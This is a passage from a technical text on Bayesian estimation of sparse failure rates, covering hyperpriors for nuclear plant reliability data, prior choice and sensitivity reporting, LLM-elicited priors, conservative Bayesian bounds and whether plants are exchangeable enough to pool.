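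When no system has failed, the data cannot distinguish a low mean failure rate μ from a wide spread of rates across systems, because either makes such records likely. Empirical Bayes breaks down because the likelihood keeps rising as μ falls to zero, so the best-fitting population is one that never fails. Full hierarchical Bayes still gives a posterior, but the hyperprior on α and the prior on the level of the rate largely determine it.

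### The dispute over the German and Swedish models

A milder form of this problem arose in two European data programmes. Germany's ZEDB project collects failures, running times and maintenance records from nuclear plants, and Sweden's T-Book is a handbook of component reliability for Nordic plants. Both used two-stage Bayesian models, as Kaplan had. Debate over these models ran from the 1990s into the 2000s and mostly concerned the hyperprior.

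Bunea, Charitos and colleagues (2003), in *Two-stage Bayesian models*, wrote their own version of the ZEDB calculation at Delft and ran it on three of the project's data sets. The calculation sums over all plausible values of α and β, so the software has to limit their range. For the first data set, with 12 plants observed for 24,000 hours each, the Delft team capped β at 5,000 hours, while ZEDB had capped it at 232,219.

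The weight on the population mean is β/(β + *t*), so these limits also limit borrowing. The Delft range caps the weight on the other plants at 17 per cent, while the ZEDB range caps it at 91 per cent. With a gamma population, the Delft interval for the plant of interest ran from 28 to 206 failures per million hours and the ZEDB interval from 33 to 130. An earlier review of the Swedish method, by Cooke, Dorrepaal and Bedford in 1995, found that plausible choices of range could change the median and the 95th percentile by a factor of up to five.

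Bunea and colleagues blame the gamma model, arguing that its likelihood has no peak, only a ridge along which α and β grow together, so no finite range captures most of the probability. This is true of only some data. When plants have equal exposure, the likelihood has a peak whenever the variance of the counts exceeds their mean. In the first data set, the variance is 3.75 and the mean is 1.5, and the peak lies at α of about 0.96 and β of about 15,000 hours. The Delft range stopped well short of this peak. In the second data set, where six plants had four failures, the counts vary no more than chance would produce, and the likelihood does keep rising along the ridge.

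The ridge is a problem even when the likelihood has a peak. Far along the ridge, α is very large, the true rates are nearly equal, and the likelihood approaches its value for identical plants, which for the first data set is about one eighteenth of the peak. A hyperprior that is flat in α and β gives this region unlimited weight, so it outweighs the region near the peak despite its lower likelihood. The wider the range of integration, the closer the result is to complete pooling.

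Eduard Hofer and his co-workers found that the results of the two-stage model depended on the order and ranges of integration, and that in the limit the plants behaved as if they were identical, as Vaurio and Jänkälä recount in *Evaluation and Comparison of Estimation Methods for Failure Rates and Probabilities*. Hofer attributed the fault to a "wrong chance mechanism" in the model and proposed a replacement. Bunea and colleagues reply that his derivation treats the plants' rates as independent at one point and as independent only for a given population at another. If the rates were fully independent, one plant's record would give no information about another's, and pooling would have no purpose. The reply defends the structure of the two-stage model well, but it does not stop the plants from behaving as if they were identical, because that problem comes from the hyperprior.

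#### Five answers from the same records

Bunea, Cooke and colleagues (2003), in *A non-parametric two-stage Bayesian model using Dirichlet distribution*, set several methods side by side on the three data sets. One was an empirical Bayes method that Jussi Vaurio had published in 1987, which matches a gamma distribution to the mean and variance of the plants' raw rates. Another was their own proposal, which assumes neither a gamma nor a lognormal. It divides the range of possible rates into a few cells and estimates how much of the population falls into each. The table adds the Delft gamma result and gives the median estimate for the plant of interest, in failures per million hours:

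| Data | Gamma (ZEDB) | Gamma (Delft) | Lognormal (ZEDB) | Vaurio | Cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 plants, 18 failures | 70 | 85 | 59 | 68 | 78 |
| 6 plants, 4 failures | 172 | 143 | 77 | 114 | 213 |
| 3 plants, 1 failure | 258 | 212 | 62 | 219 | 475 |

The largest and smallest answers differ by a factor of 1.4 in the first row, 2.8 in the second and 7.6 in the third. The order of the methods also changes between rows, so an analyst could not correct for the choice of method by a fixed amount.

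Some of the individual figures also look wrong. In the second data set, the plant of interest had two failures in 12,000 hours, or 167 per million hours, and the whole pool had 74 per million hours. A pooled estimate ought to fall between the two, yet the ZEDB gamma median lies above both. Its 90 per cent interval, from 122 to 345, is also narrower in relative terms than the interval from complete pooling of four failures. Four failures are too few to give that much precision, so most of it must come from the hyperprior and its ranges.

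The cell method avoids unlimited ranges because its hyperprior is a proper distribution, but the analyst must choose the number of cells and their boundaries, and Bunea and colleagues report some sensitivity to both. Vaurio's method is simple enough for hand calculation, but it fails when all the counts are zero or when only two plants are in the pool. It can also give too low a failure rate for a plant with no recorded failures. In one test, five plants had five failures each in 10,000 hours and the sixth had none. Vaurio's estimate for the sixth was 58 per million hours, against 130 from the cell method. Bunea and colleagues suspect this is because the method uses the sixth plant's record twice, first to help set the spread between plants and then to estimate that plant's own rate from the spread.

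#### The lognormal as a remedy

ZEDB recommended a lognormal population, and Bunea and colleagues agreed. With a lognormal, identical plants correspond to the single value σ = 0 instead of a ridge that runs to infinity. For the first data set, they found a visible peak in the likelihood and report that any rectangle of parameter values around it gives practically the same answer. For the third, with one failure among three plants, they found no peak, and the probability was concentrated near σ = 0.

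The hyperprior that ZEDB used is still a problem because it is proportional to 1/σ², which rises without limit as σ falls. It gives nine times as much weight to values of σ between 0.01 and 0.1 as to all values above 0.1. The Delft calculations used only values of σ from 0.1 upward, and this lower limit keeps the result from collapsing to identical plants.

A formal rule for "non-informative" hyperpriors does not settle the matter either. Bunea and colleagues compared four ways of applying Jeffreys' rule to the lognormal model. These differ only in whether the analyst describes the population by σ, by its standard deviation or by its coefficient of variation, and in which parameters the analyst treats as independent. The four medians lie between 55 and 61 failures per million hours for 12 plants, but are 77, 48, 20 and 49 for six plants.

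### Why a few systems are not enough

Longer records do not remove this sensitivity. Bunea and colleagues point out that as the running time grows, each plant's rate becomes known exactly, but the number of plants stays the same. They conclude that with about ten plants, observations never dominate the hyperprior. The abstract of the journal version, *Two-stage Bayesian models* (Bunea, Charitos and colleagues, 2005), repeats the point.

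A small number of systems gives only a rough estimate of σ, the standard deviation of the log failure rates across the population, even when each system's rate is known exactly. If the natural logarithms of five known rates come from a normal distribution and have a sample standard deviation of 1, the 95 per cent confidence interval for σ runs from 0.6 to 2.9. At the lower end, the 95th percentile of the population's failure rates is seven times the 5th. At the upper end, it is more than 12,000 times the 5th. With ten systems and the same sample standard deviation, the interval runs from 0.7 to 1.8. In real pools σ is even less certain, because the systems' rates are themselves uncertain.

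### Choosing a prior for the spread

In *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models*, Gelman (2006) studied the case in which each group's true effect comes from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. He shows that the data can never rule out σ = 0, because chance could have produced any differences between the group results. The likelihood therefore approaches a positive value as σ falls to zero. A prior that is uniform on the logarithm of σ puts infinite weight on values near zero, so the posterior collapses onto σ = 0.

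This result explains much of the engineers' dispute. Kurt Pörn's hyperprior for the Swedish data is uniform on the logarithm of the coefficient of variation. It belongs to the family that Gelman rules out, and it gives finite results only because of the limits of integration.

Analysts commonly tried to avoid the problem by using a proper distribution that is almost uniform on the logarithm, the inverse-gamma(ε, ε) with a small ε such as 0.001. Gelman found that this hides the problem without solving it. He tested it on results from eight schools that had coached pupils for the Scholastic Aptitude Test. With a uniform prior on σ itself, the data supported any value up to about 20 points. With an inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior on σ², the posterior nearly reproduced the prior, which lies mostly between 0.5 and 5, and the schools' estimates shrank much further towards their mean. Setting ε to 0.001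 pushed σ even closer to zero. The results therefore depended on the choice of ε, which analysts had thought harmless.

Kelly and Atwood may have run into a version of this problem without noticing. For the offsite power records, they describe "diffuse" gamma hyperpriors with both parameters at 0.0001, and they note that the 95th percentile of such a distribution is about 10^(−220). As a prior on the coefficient of variation, this distribution makes it nearly certain that all sites have the same rate, and the data favour a spread by only 3.6 to 1, which is too little to overturn it. Yet their reported interval for the population is 0.02 to 0.20 a year, much wider than the 0.06 to 0.12 or so that identical sites would give, probably because the simulation stayed near the empirical Bayes values at which they started it. Their conclusion still holds, because a lognormal model with a uniform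 prior on σ gave nearly the same interval, 0.02 to 0.24.

Gelman recommended a uniform prior on σ for pools of five or more groups. This prior gives a proper posterior only with three or more groups. With one or two, the posterior for σ concentrates at infinity and the model does no pooling. With three or four, the posterior has a long upper tail, so the model tends to overestimate the spread and pool too little. When Gelman kept only the first three schools, the uniform prior left substantial probability on unreasonably high values of σ. He replaced it with a half-Cauchy, which is fairly flat up to a chosen scale and then declines slowly, and set the scale at 25 points, a little above the spread he expected.

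Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, argued that the half-Cauchy should replace the inverse-gamma as the default wherever the analyst needs a proper prior. Gelman later moved to a tighter prior, the unit half-normal, which is the positive half of a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. He reports this change in *How about zero-excluding priors for hierarchical variance parameters to improve computation* (2018), on his blog. For analysts who want a single best-fitting σ, as in empirical Bayes, he describes priors that keep the estimate from being exactly zero but let it come as close to zero as the data require. Such a prior would keep sparse data from being completely pooled merely because the few failures happened to occur at different plants.

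These recommendations come from models with normal data, and Gelman expected the reasoning to carry over to others. For failure rates the natural scale is the logarithm, and the priors then have concrete meanings. The table converts each into the ratio between the 95th and 5th percentiles of a lognormal population:

| Prior on σ | Ratio at the prior's median | Chance that the ratio exceeds 100 |
|---|---|---|
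| Uniform from 0 to 5 | 3,700 | 72% |
| Half-Cauchy, scale 1 | 27 | 40% |
| Half-normal, scale 1 | 9 | 16% |

The uniform prior that Kelly and Atwood used with their lognormal model favours systems that differ by factors of thousands, although it looks neutral. With 23 or more records, this may have little effect on the estimates. With four, it would lead the model to share very little information between systems.

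The half-Cauchy prior gives a new system an infinite expected failure rate when averaged over σ, because the prior's tail falls off slowly while the mean of a lognormal grows as e^(σ²/2). A simulation would still print a finite number, but that number would depend on how long the simulation ran. Systems with their own records avoid this problem because their data rule out enormous rates. For a new system, an analyst who needs a mean has to use a prior with a lighter tail or cap the rate.

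Earlier pools give some guidance on the scale. Their coefficients of variation are about 0.7 for lost offsite power, 0.85 for the 1984 shutdowns, 2 for the digital equipment and 2.7 for Example 8.2. For a lognormal, these correspond to σ between roughly 0.6 and 1.5, a range to which the unit half-normal gives reasonable weight. The two largest coefficients come from gamma and beta fits whose shape is in doubt, and all four describe mature equipment in one industry.

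## Prior beliefs about the rate itself and how to report their effect

A prior on the spread determines how much a system's estimate borrows from other systems, and a prior on the level of the rate determines the value the estimate moves toward. The level matters most when a system has no recorded failures, because the prior then supplies all of the numerator of the posterior mean. Analysts with a large pool can estimate the level from the pool. Those with a small pool, or none, usually turn to generic industry data, expert judgement, or one of two priors designed to add little information.

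### Four priors for one clean record

One site in Kelly and Atwood's records had no loss of offsite power in 10.1 years. The generic industry prior for this site is the gamma(2.1, 23 years) distribution that they fitted to all 23 records.

People who know the equipment find it easier to say how often they expect a failure, and what rate would surprise them, than to choose *a* and *b*, so their judgement needs translating into a distribution. Suppose an engineer expects one loss every 50 years at this site and is 95 per cent sure that the rate is below one every 17 years. A gamma(1, 50 years) distribution fits both statements. It is equivalent to watching the site for 50 years and seeing one loss, so it is useful to ask whether the engineer would claim that much evidence, since someone with ten years' experience may not wish to.

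The Jeffreys prior, gamma(0.5, 0), is uniform on the square root of the rate. On that scale the uncertainty in a count is about the same whatever the true rate, so a uniform distribution favours no region over another. Jeffreys' rule also gives the same answer whether the analyst works with the rate, its logarithm or the mean time between failures. A flat prior lacks this property, since a prior that is flat on the rate is far from flat on its logarithm.

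The constrained noninformative prior is for an analyst who trusts a published average but knows nothing about the variation around it. It keeps the average as its mean, *m*, and is otherwise as diffuse as possible. The derivation again uses the square root of the rate, and measures diffuseness by entropy. Among distributions that give the rate a mean of *m*, the one with the most entropy for the square root is the positive half of a normal distribution. The rate itself then has a gamma(0.5, 0.5/*m*) distribution. With the industry mean of 0.091 losses a year, the prior is gamma(0.5, 5.5 years).

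The table shows each prior updated with the same record, with rates in losses per year. The second column gives the weight on the prior mean, *b*/(*b* + *t*). The last column gives the estimate if the site had suffered one loss in the 10.1 years.

| Prior | Weight on prior mean | Posterior mean | 90% credible interval | Posterior mean after one loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic industry, gamma(2.1, 23) | 0.69 | 0.063 | 0.012 to 0.15 | 0.094 |
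| Expert, gamma(1, 50) | 0.83 | 0.017 | 0.0009 to 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Constrained noninformative, gamma(0.5, 5.5) | 0.35 | 0.032 | 0.0001 to 0.12 | 0.096 |
| Jeffreys, gamma(0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.050 | 0.0002 to 0.19 | 0.15 |

The estimates differ by a factor of nearly four, and the highest comes from the industry-data prior, which is based on the most evidence. If a safety rule required a mean below 0.06 a year, the site would fail under that prior and pass under the other three.

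The constrained noninformative prior has the same mean as the industry prior but gives half the estimate. When no failures have been recorded, the posterior mean is *m* × *b*/(*b* + *t*), so weakening a prior while keeping its mean always lowers the estimate. The vaguer prior is therefore not more cautious here, and even the upper end of its interval is lower than with the industry prior, 0.12 against 0.15.

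The prior is also less diffuse than its name suggests. It gives a 2.5 per cent chance that the true rate is less than a thousandth of the mean, but only about a 1 in 640 chance that it is more than ten times the mean. An analyst who uses it for an unfamiliar system has almost ruled out a rate more than ten times the mean, which is often the concern that prompted the study.

A single loss triples the Jeffreys and constrained noninformative estimates, doubles the expert's and raises the industry estimate by about half. The two diffuse priors each count as only half a failure, so one real failure outweighs them.

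### Priors from language models

Some statisticians have begun to ask large language models for priors instead of human experts. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested this on regressions with few data points. They asked two models, one from Anthropic and a smaller one from Google, for a mean and standard deviation for each variable's effect on an outcome such as a house price. They then compared predictions made with these priors against those from the best standard methods. None of their tests involved failure rates.

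The models' means sometimes improved predictions. The test that best guards against memorised data used 1,434 New York house sales from May and June 2026, after the models were trained. With 20 sales to learn from, the prior cut prediction error by 5.8 per cent compared with the best standard method, but with 100 sales there was no gain. On 18 further problems, which Zou and Liu selected by a rule fixed in advance, the prior clearly helped on six and made predictions 9 to 57 per cent worse on four.

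The stated uncertainties were unreliable. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true value 10 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the problem. Zou and Liu also cite a test by Hobor and colleagues of eleven models, in which such intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time.

Averaging 20 answers was no more accurate than using one. The errors of repeated answers from one model had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99, and rewording the question or switching to the other company's model made little difference. Treating the answers as independent evidence is dangerous because the interval narrows with each answer while the shared error stays the same. In Zou and Liu's simulation, the coverage of nominal 90 per cent intervals fell sharply as the number of answers grew.

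If each answer's 90 per cent interval contains the truth 90 per cent of the time and the answers' errors have a correlation of 0.95, combining ten answers as if they were independent gives a "90 per cent" interval that contains the truth about 41 per cent of the time. With 20 answers the figure is 29 per cent, because together they carry only about as much information as 1.05 independent answers. For a failure rate, counting ten repetitions of the engineer's gamma(1, 50 years) prior as independent would produce gamma(10, 500 years). The upper end of the prior's 90 per cent interval would fall from 58 times the lower end to about three times, and no site could run long enough to correct the error.

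When Zou and Liu removed the variables' names, the Anthropic model gave the same neutral answer each time, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, so its useful information came from recognising the variables. A model asked about diesel generators may likewise be recalling published handbooks that the analyst already uses, in which case the analyst would count the same evidence twice. In three problems built from physical and economic formulas, the smaller model got the direction of every effect right but the sizes wrong, which is a concern for failure rates because they have a size but no direction.

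To address the unreliable uncertainties, Zou and Liu keep the model's mean and let the data determine how tightly the prior clusters around it. In one test, this cut the harm from a badly wrong mean about fourfold. The method would break down on a record with no failures, much as empirical Bayes does when no system has failed, because the best-fitting prior would carry no weight and the estimate would return to zero.

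Most of these results come from the smaller model, as Zou and Liu acknowledge, and they did not measure error correlations between frontier models. Until someone runs a similar audit on failure rates, a model's answers are best treated as a single opinion of unknown quality, even if the analyst queries it many times.

### Checking a prior against the record

Prior-data conflict occurs when a system's record would be very surprising if the prior were right. To check for it, the analyst calculates the probability, under the prior, of a count at least as extreme as the one observed. For a gamma prior, the negative binomial distribution gives this probability.

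The check works well when there are failures. One site in Kelly and Atwood's records had five losses in 21.5 years. The probability of five or more losses in that time is about 1 in 400 under the engineer's gamma(1, 50 years) prior and about 1 in 10 under the industry prior. An analyst who used the engineer's prior despite the conflict would estimate 0.084 losses a year, compared with a raw estimate of 0.23.

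The check has almost no power when the record shows no losses. The probability of no losses in 10.1 years is 0.47 under the industry prior, 0.59 under the constrained noninformative prior and 0.83 under the engineer's, so none of the three conflicts with the record, and the most optimistic fits best. A record with no losses can conflict only with a prior that is too pessimistic, and only after a long time. The probability of no losses would not fall below 5 per cent until the site had run for 73 years under the industry prior, or about 2,200 years under the constrained noninformative prior. A more diffuse prior allows a wider range of counts, so the check can reveal less. The Jeffreys prior cannot be checked this way, because its total probability is infinite and it makes no prediction before there are data.

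The check takes a few minutes of arithmetic, but the analyst also needs a plan in case it finds a conflict. One option is to replace the prior with a default when the data disagree with it by a set amount. Zou and Liu tested such a rule and found that it kept some harmful priors. The rule's error exceeded that of the best choice by up to 13.9 per cent, compared with 7.5 per cent for a mixture prior.

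A mixture prior combines two distributions with chosen weights, and Bayes' theorem adjusts the weights according to how well each distribution predicted the data. Suppose an analyst gives the engineer's prior a weight of 0.8 and the constrained noninformative prior 0.2. After five losses in 21.5 years, the weight on the engineer's prior falls to 0.16 and the estimate is 0.18 a year, much closer to the raw rate of 0.23. After 10.1 years without a loss, that weight rises to 0.85 and the estimate is 0.019 a year. The mixture therefore protects against an optimistic expert only after failures have occurred.

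### What a regulator asks for

Readers cannot detect a bad prior from a sparse failure record, so they need to see how much of a risk estimate came from the prior. Drug regulators have faced the same problem in trials with few patients. *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) is a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for companies that want to base a trial's main conclusion on a Bayesian analysis. Most of its nonbinding recommendations would apply to a failure rate with little change.

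The company should specify the prior in full before the trial and justify it. It should set the criteria for choosing sources in advance, review all the relevant evidence, including any that casts doubt on the treatment, and show that it did not select only favourable studies. It should also simulate the trial over a broad range of true effects to see what happens when the prior is wrong, and plan sensitivity analyses.

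For those simulations, the FDA distinguishes the analysis prior, which the company will use on the real data, from design priors, which generate the true values. We can do the same for the site without losses by drawing true rates from the industry distribution and estimating them with the engineer's prior. Over many sites with 10.1 years of data each, the average estimate would be 0.032 losses a year and the average true rate 0.091, so the engineer's prior would understate the risk almost threefold. A single site's record without losses could not reveal this error.

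The draft also recommends reporting the prior's influence as an effective sample size, the number of patients whose data would carry the same information, and suggests comparing this with the size of the trial. For a gamma prior, the natural equivalent of the number of patients is the exposure *b*, and its share of the total information is the weight in the table's second column. This measure can mislead when a system has had no failures. The Jeffreys prior has zero exposure and therefore no weight, yet its half a failure is the whole numerator of the estimate. A report on such a system should therefore give the prior's failures as well as its exposure.

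Discounting borrowed evidence also affects drug trials and failure estimates differently. In the children's trials the FDA describes, undiscounted adult results might meet the criteria for success on their own and overwhelm the children's data, so discounting them is cautious. With failure rates, the borrowed evidence usually contains failures that the system's own record lacks. Halving the weight of the industry prior, from gamma(2.1, 23) to gamma(1.05, 11.5), lowers the site's estimate from 0.063 to 0.049. An analyst who discounts other systems' failures because they may not be relevant is making an optimistic assumption and should have to defend it.

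In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials* (*JAMA*, March 2026), Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek reduce the reporting requirements to stating the prior clearly and letting readers assess its influence on the result. They add that the data model deserves the same scrutiny, which for failures means the Poisson assumption and the definition of a failure. They regard it as a major break with the past that the FDA no longer insists on controlling the false positive rate when the prior is informative, although it still does when the prior is noninformative. With an informative prior, the main safeguard is then the quality of the prior itself.

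The Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society reported that the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, was concerned that companies could find parts of the guidance on priors, documentation and sensitivity analysis too burdensome. For a single failure rate, the burden is small. The analyst can publish the count, the exposure and a table like the one above. With a gamma prior, any reader can then substitute another *a* and *b* and recompute the mean by hand.

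The useful rows in the table are priors that an informed critic might hold. Three mild variations on one prior will always make the results look stable, and including every conceivable prior will always make them look too scattered to use. The analyst can also work backwards from the decision. If the limit were 0.1 losses a year, a prior worth 23 years would need a mean of 0.14, about 1.6 times the industry average, to push the clean site over it. Engineers can then discuss whether this site could be that much worse than average. When reasonable rows fall on both sides of the limit, as they do for a limit of 0.06, the data do not settle the decision, and averaging the rows would hide the disagreement.

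### Reporting a band from a set of priors

Imprecise probability extends the table of priors to a whole set of plausible priors. The analyst updates every prior in the set and reports the range of the answers. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses such a set within a hierarchical model of AI reliability and argues that choosing any single prior is often controversial. Its introductory example is a coin that lands heads three times in ten flips. If the prior is worth two flips and its mean may lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the estimated probability of heads lies between 3/12 and 5/12.

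For the site without losses, suppose the prior mean could range from the engineer's 0.02 to the industry's 0.09 a year, and the prior could carry the weight of 5 to 50 years of data. The low mean with the weak prior gives the lowest posterior mean, 0.1/15.1 = 0.007. The high mean with the strong prior gives the highest, 4.5/60.1 = 0.075. The highest posterior mean is 11 times the lowest, although the highest prior mean is only 4.5 times the lowest.

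More years without a loss lower both ends of the band but increase the ratio between them. After 100 such years, the band would run from 0.001 to 0.03, a factor of about 30. The ratio grows because the priors are equivalent to different numbers of failures, from 0.1 to 4.5, and no real failure has occurred to dilute the difference. A single loss in the first 10.1 years would narrow the band to between 0.033 and 0.096, a factor of three.

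The band is too wide to use when it includes the value on which a decision depends. Its width also depends on the limits of the set of priors, which are themselves prior beliefs. If the analyst allows the prior mean of a rate to take any positive value, the band runs from zero to infinity whatever the data. The band for a probability of failure on demand stays bounded because the probability cannot exceed one. With a prior worth two demands and no other restriction, 50 starts without a failure give a band from 0 to 2/52, or 3.8 per cent. The lower end is useless, but the upper end may be enough for a decision that only needs a ceiling. The calculation takes little computing for one system, but in a hierarchical model the analyst has to repeat the full simulation for many priors.

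### The worst case consistent with a few beliefs

Conservative Bayesian inference, which grew out of work on safety-critical software, requires even less from the analyst. An assessor may be able to defend only a single statement, such as "I am 90 per cent sure that the rate is no more than 0.05 a year", rather than a whole distribution. The method considers all the prior distributions consistent with that statement and reports the worst result that any of them gives after updating on the data.

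For a clean record the worst case has a simple form. Let *c* be the assessor's confidence that the rate is at most *r*. To make the posterior mean as high as possible, the 90 per cent of belief below the limit must sit exactly at the limit. The remaining 10 per cent must sit at one higher rate. If that rate were extremely high, the clean record would nearly rule it out, and if it were only just above *r*, it would hardly raise the mean. The most damaging value turns out to be 1/*t* above the final estimate, and the result is

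worst-case posterior mean = *r* + *w*/*t*, where *w* e^(*w* + 1) = (1 − *c*)/*c*

With 90 per cent confidence, *w* is about 0.04. The assessor can also ask for the highest rate that might still have to be allowed in order to reach 95 per cent posterior confidence. When *c* is below 95 per cent, that bound is *r* + ln(19(1 − *c*)/*c*)/*t*. The table applies both formulas to the site with no losses in 10.1 years and a limit of 0.05 a year:

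| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 0.05 | Worst-case mean | Worst-case 95% bound |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.054 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.078 | 0.34 |

The conservatism has little effect on the bound when the assessor is confident. At 50 per cent confidence, however, the 95 per cent bound is higher than the 0.30 that a classical calculation gives with no prior, so using the stated belief gives a worse answer than leaving it out. The worst-case prior in that row puts half of its probability on a rate just above the bound, which nobody would regard as a fair account of their beliefs.

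The worst-case mean never falls below *r*, however long the site runs without a loss, because the method assumes that the rate is exactly *r*, here 0.05, if the assessor is right. A century of clean operation would lower the mean only from 0.054 to 0.0504. Getting below *r* requires another belief. For software, an assessor may be able to give a probability that the program contains no fault of the relevant kind, so that its failure rate is exactly zero. Setting *r* to zero in the formula makes the worst-case mean *w*/*t*, which falls steadily as the clean record grows. This approach does not suit a power grid, for which a rate of exactly zero is not credible.

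Different questions also have different worst-case priors. In the 90 per cent row, the prior that maximises the mean puts its upper 10 per cent at 0.15 losses a year, while the prior that gives the 95 per cent bound puts it at just over 0.12. In a risk study that multiplies the frequency of a power loss by the failure probabilities of several safety systems, an analyst who takes the worst case for each factor may be combining priors that no single assessor could hold together. Each factor then adds conservatism, and the product can be too high to help anyone choose between designs.

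## Deciding which facilities and industries belong in one pool

The gamma(2.1, 23 years) prior for lost offsite power assumes that the 23 records belong together. Before fitting the prior, the analyst has to judge whether the systems are exchangeable, because this can't be calculated from a formula. If they are not, the analyst can split the pool, adjust for the known differences or give some of the evidence less weight.

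### What exchangeability means

Failure rates are exchangeable if the analyst's joint probability distribution for them stays the same however the systems are relabelled. For two reactors, the analyst must think that rates of 1 and 5 shutdowns a year are exactly as probable as 5 and 1, and likewise for every other pair of values. Exchangeability therefore depends on what the analyst knows. Someone who has only a list of names may judge the reactors exchangeable, while a colleague who knows that one has an old switchyard may not, and both can be reasoning correctly.

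Rates can be exchangeable even when they are very different. Suppose an engineer knows that one of two reactors has a faulty relay and shuts down five times a year, and that the other shuts down once a year, but doesn't know which is which. These rates are exchangeable because swapping the reactors' labels wouldn't change what the engineer believes about the rates.

Exchangeability also differs from independence. In a two-level model the rates are independent only once the population distribution is fixed. While its mean is uncertain, a high rate at one site suggests that rates are high in general, and this raises the estimates for the other sites. If M is the unknown population mean and σ² is the variance of the true rates around it, the correlation between any two rates is

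Var(M) / (Var(M) + σ²)

The correlation between two systems' loss rates is one when the systems are identical, because σ², the variance of the rates around the pool mean M, is then zero. The correlation is zero when the analyst already knows M, and then one system's record doesn't affect another's estimate. If M is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15 losses a year and the standard deviation of the rates around M is 0.06, the correlation is 0.41.

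The faulty relay gives the two reactors' rates a correlation of −1, so shutdowns at one reactor should lower the estimate for the other, and pooling would move the estimates the wrong way. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in the 1930s that if rates are exchangeable and the analyst could keep adding systems of the same kind without limit, the rates must behave like independent draws from one unknown distribution, which is the two-level model. Such rates cannot be negatively correlated. The relay example cannot be extended this way because exactly one of the two reactors is faulty. An analyst can therefore check a proposed pool by asking what the next member would be and whether they would expect the same of it as of the others.

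### The young reactors of 1984

The earlier sections used the population fitted to the 66 reactors in Example 8.1, but those reactors fail this check. Nine of them began commercial operation in 1984 or later, and all nine are among the 19 with the highest shutdown rates. If the starting date were unrelated to the rate, the chance of all nine falling in that group would be about 1 in 400,000. Newer reactors have short records, so their estimated rates vary more by chance. This could put several near the top, but it would also put some near the bottom, and none of the nine is there.

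Engineers had reason to expect more shutdowns at young reactors before they saw any counts, because a new plant has undiscovered faults and a crew that is still learning. Ignoring this difference mainly distorts the estimates for the young reactors. Pooling cut Callaway's estimate from 7.98 to 4.93 shutdowns per 1,000 hours by pulling it towards a mean that comes mostly from mature plants. Including the young reactors also widens the fitted spread, so the estimates for the other 57 shrink less towards the mean.

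One fix is to pool the young reactors separately. Suppose they have a mean of 4 shutdowns per 1,000 hours and the same relative spread as the full pool. Callaway, with 12 shutdowns in 1,500 hours, then has an estimated rate of (1.39 + 12)/(0.35 + 1.5), or 7.2 per 1,000 hours. But nine reactors give only rough estimates of their population's mean and spread, so the hyperprior matters much more than it did with 66. Splitting again by manufacturer and then by size soon leaves pools of one or two reactors.

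Adding age to the model as an explanatory variable avoids some of this loss. With *y*ᵢ equal to 1 for a young reactor and 0 for a mature one, the upper level becomes

ln λᵢ = b₀ + b₁*y*ᵢ + εᵢ, εᵢ ~ normal(0, σ²)

e^(b₁) is the ratio of a typical young reactor's rate to a typical mature one's. The model pulls each estimate towards the typical rate for its age group but uses data from all 66 reactors to estimate σ. Exchangeability now needs to hold only for the εᵢ, the differences that remain after accounting for age. If young reactors differ from one another more than mature ones do, a shared σ is wrong and the model will shrink the estimates for the worst young reactors too far. Replacing *y*ᵢ with the logarithm of the reactor's age would remove the arbitrary cutoff between a plant that opened in December 1983 and one that opened a month later.

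Sparse data severely limit this repair. In Example 8.2, standby equipment at 68 plants failed six times. Suppose half the plants had one design and all six failures occurred at those plants. The likelihood would keep rising as b₁ grew, and the best-fitting model would give the other 34 plants a failure probability of zero. A prior on b₁ prevents this. For example, a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a 68 per cent chance that the two designs differ by a factor of less than 2.7.

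The analyst must also avoid searching through variables for one that happens to separate the failures. An irrelevant characteristic that divides the plants in half has a 1 in 32 chance of putting all six failures on one side. With 20 such characteristics, unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one does so is 47 per cent. Age is a convincing explanation in Example 8.1 because there is an engineering reason for it as well as a striking ranking.

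### Testing whether the data can be pooled

Analysts often begin with a test of whether all the systems could share one rate. If *E*ᵢ is the number of failures that system *i* would have at the pooled rate, the usual statistic is

X² = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *E*ᵢ)² / *E*ᵢ

For *k* identical systems with reasonably large expected counts, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. A value in the top 5 per cent of that distribution counts as evidence that the rates differ. A common rule is to pool the data completely if the test does not reject a shared rate.

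The rule fails when the expected counts are far below one. If the 68 plants in Example 8.2 had equal numbers of demands, each would expect 0.09 failures, and X² could take only a few values. It is 62 if the six failures occur at six different plants and 85 if one plant has two of them. The 5 per cent limit is 87, so the test can reject only if the failures cluster more than that. It rejects about 1 per cent of the time if the plants are identical, and about 40 per cent of the time if they differ as widely as the fitted beta distribution implies. In the other 60 per cent of cases, an analyst who followed the rule would give the worst plants the same estimate as the best. With a single failure and equal exposures, X² equals *k* − 1 whichever system has failed, so the test cannot detect any difference between systems.

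Unequal exposures can cause the opposite error, in which the test rejects identical systems too often. Suppose that ten established systems each expect one failure, and ten new ones each expect 0.01. A failure at any new system adds about 98 to X², which is more than enough to reject. The chance of at least one such failure is nearly 10 per cent, so the test rejects identical systems about twice as often as its nominal 5 per cent. Analysts can correct the false alarms by simulation, distributing the observed failures at random in proportion to exposure and counting how often X² is at least as large as the observed value. Simulation cannot fix the low power that comes from having only six failures.

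Correctly rejecting a common failure rate may not help much in choosing an estimate. For the pump records that Gribok and colleagues examined, the test clearly rejected a common rate, yet the industry average was among the best predictors of later performance. Estimating how much the rates vary between systems, with an interval that reflects the uncertainty, is more useful than testing whether they are the same.

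### Pools that cross sites, regions and industries

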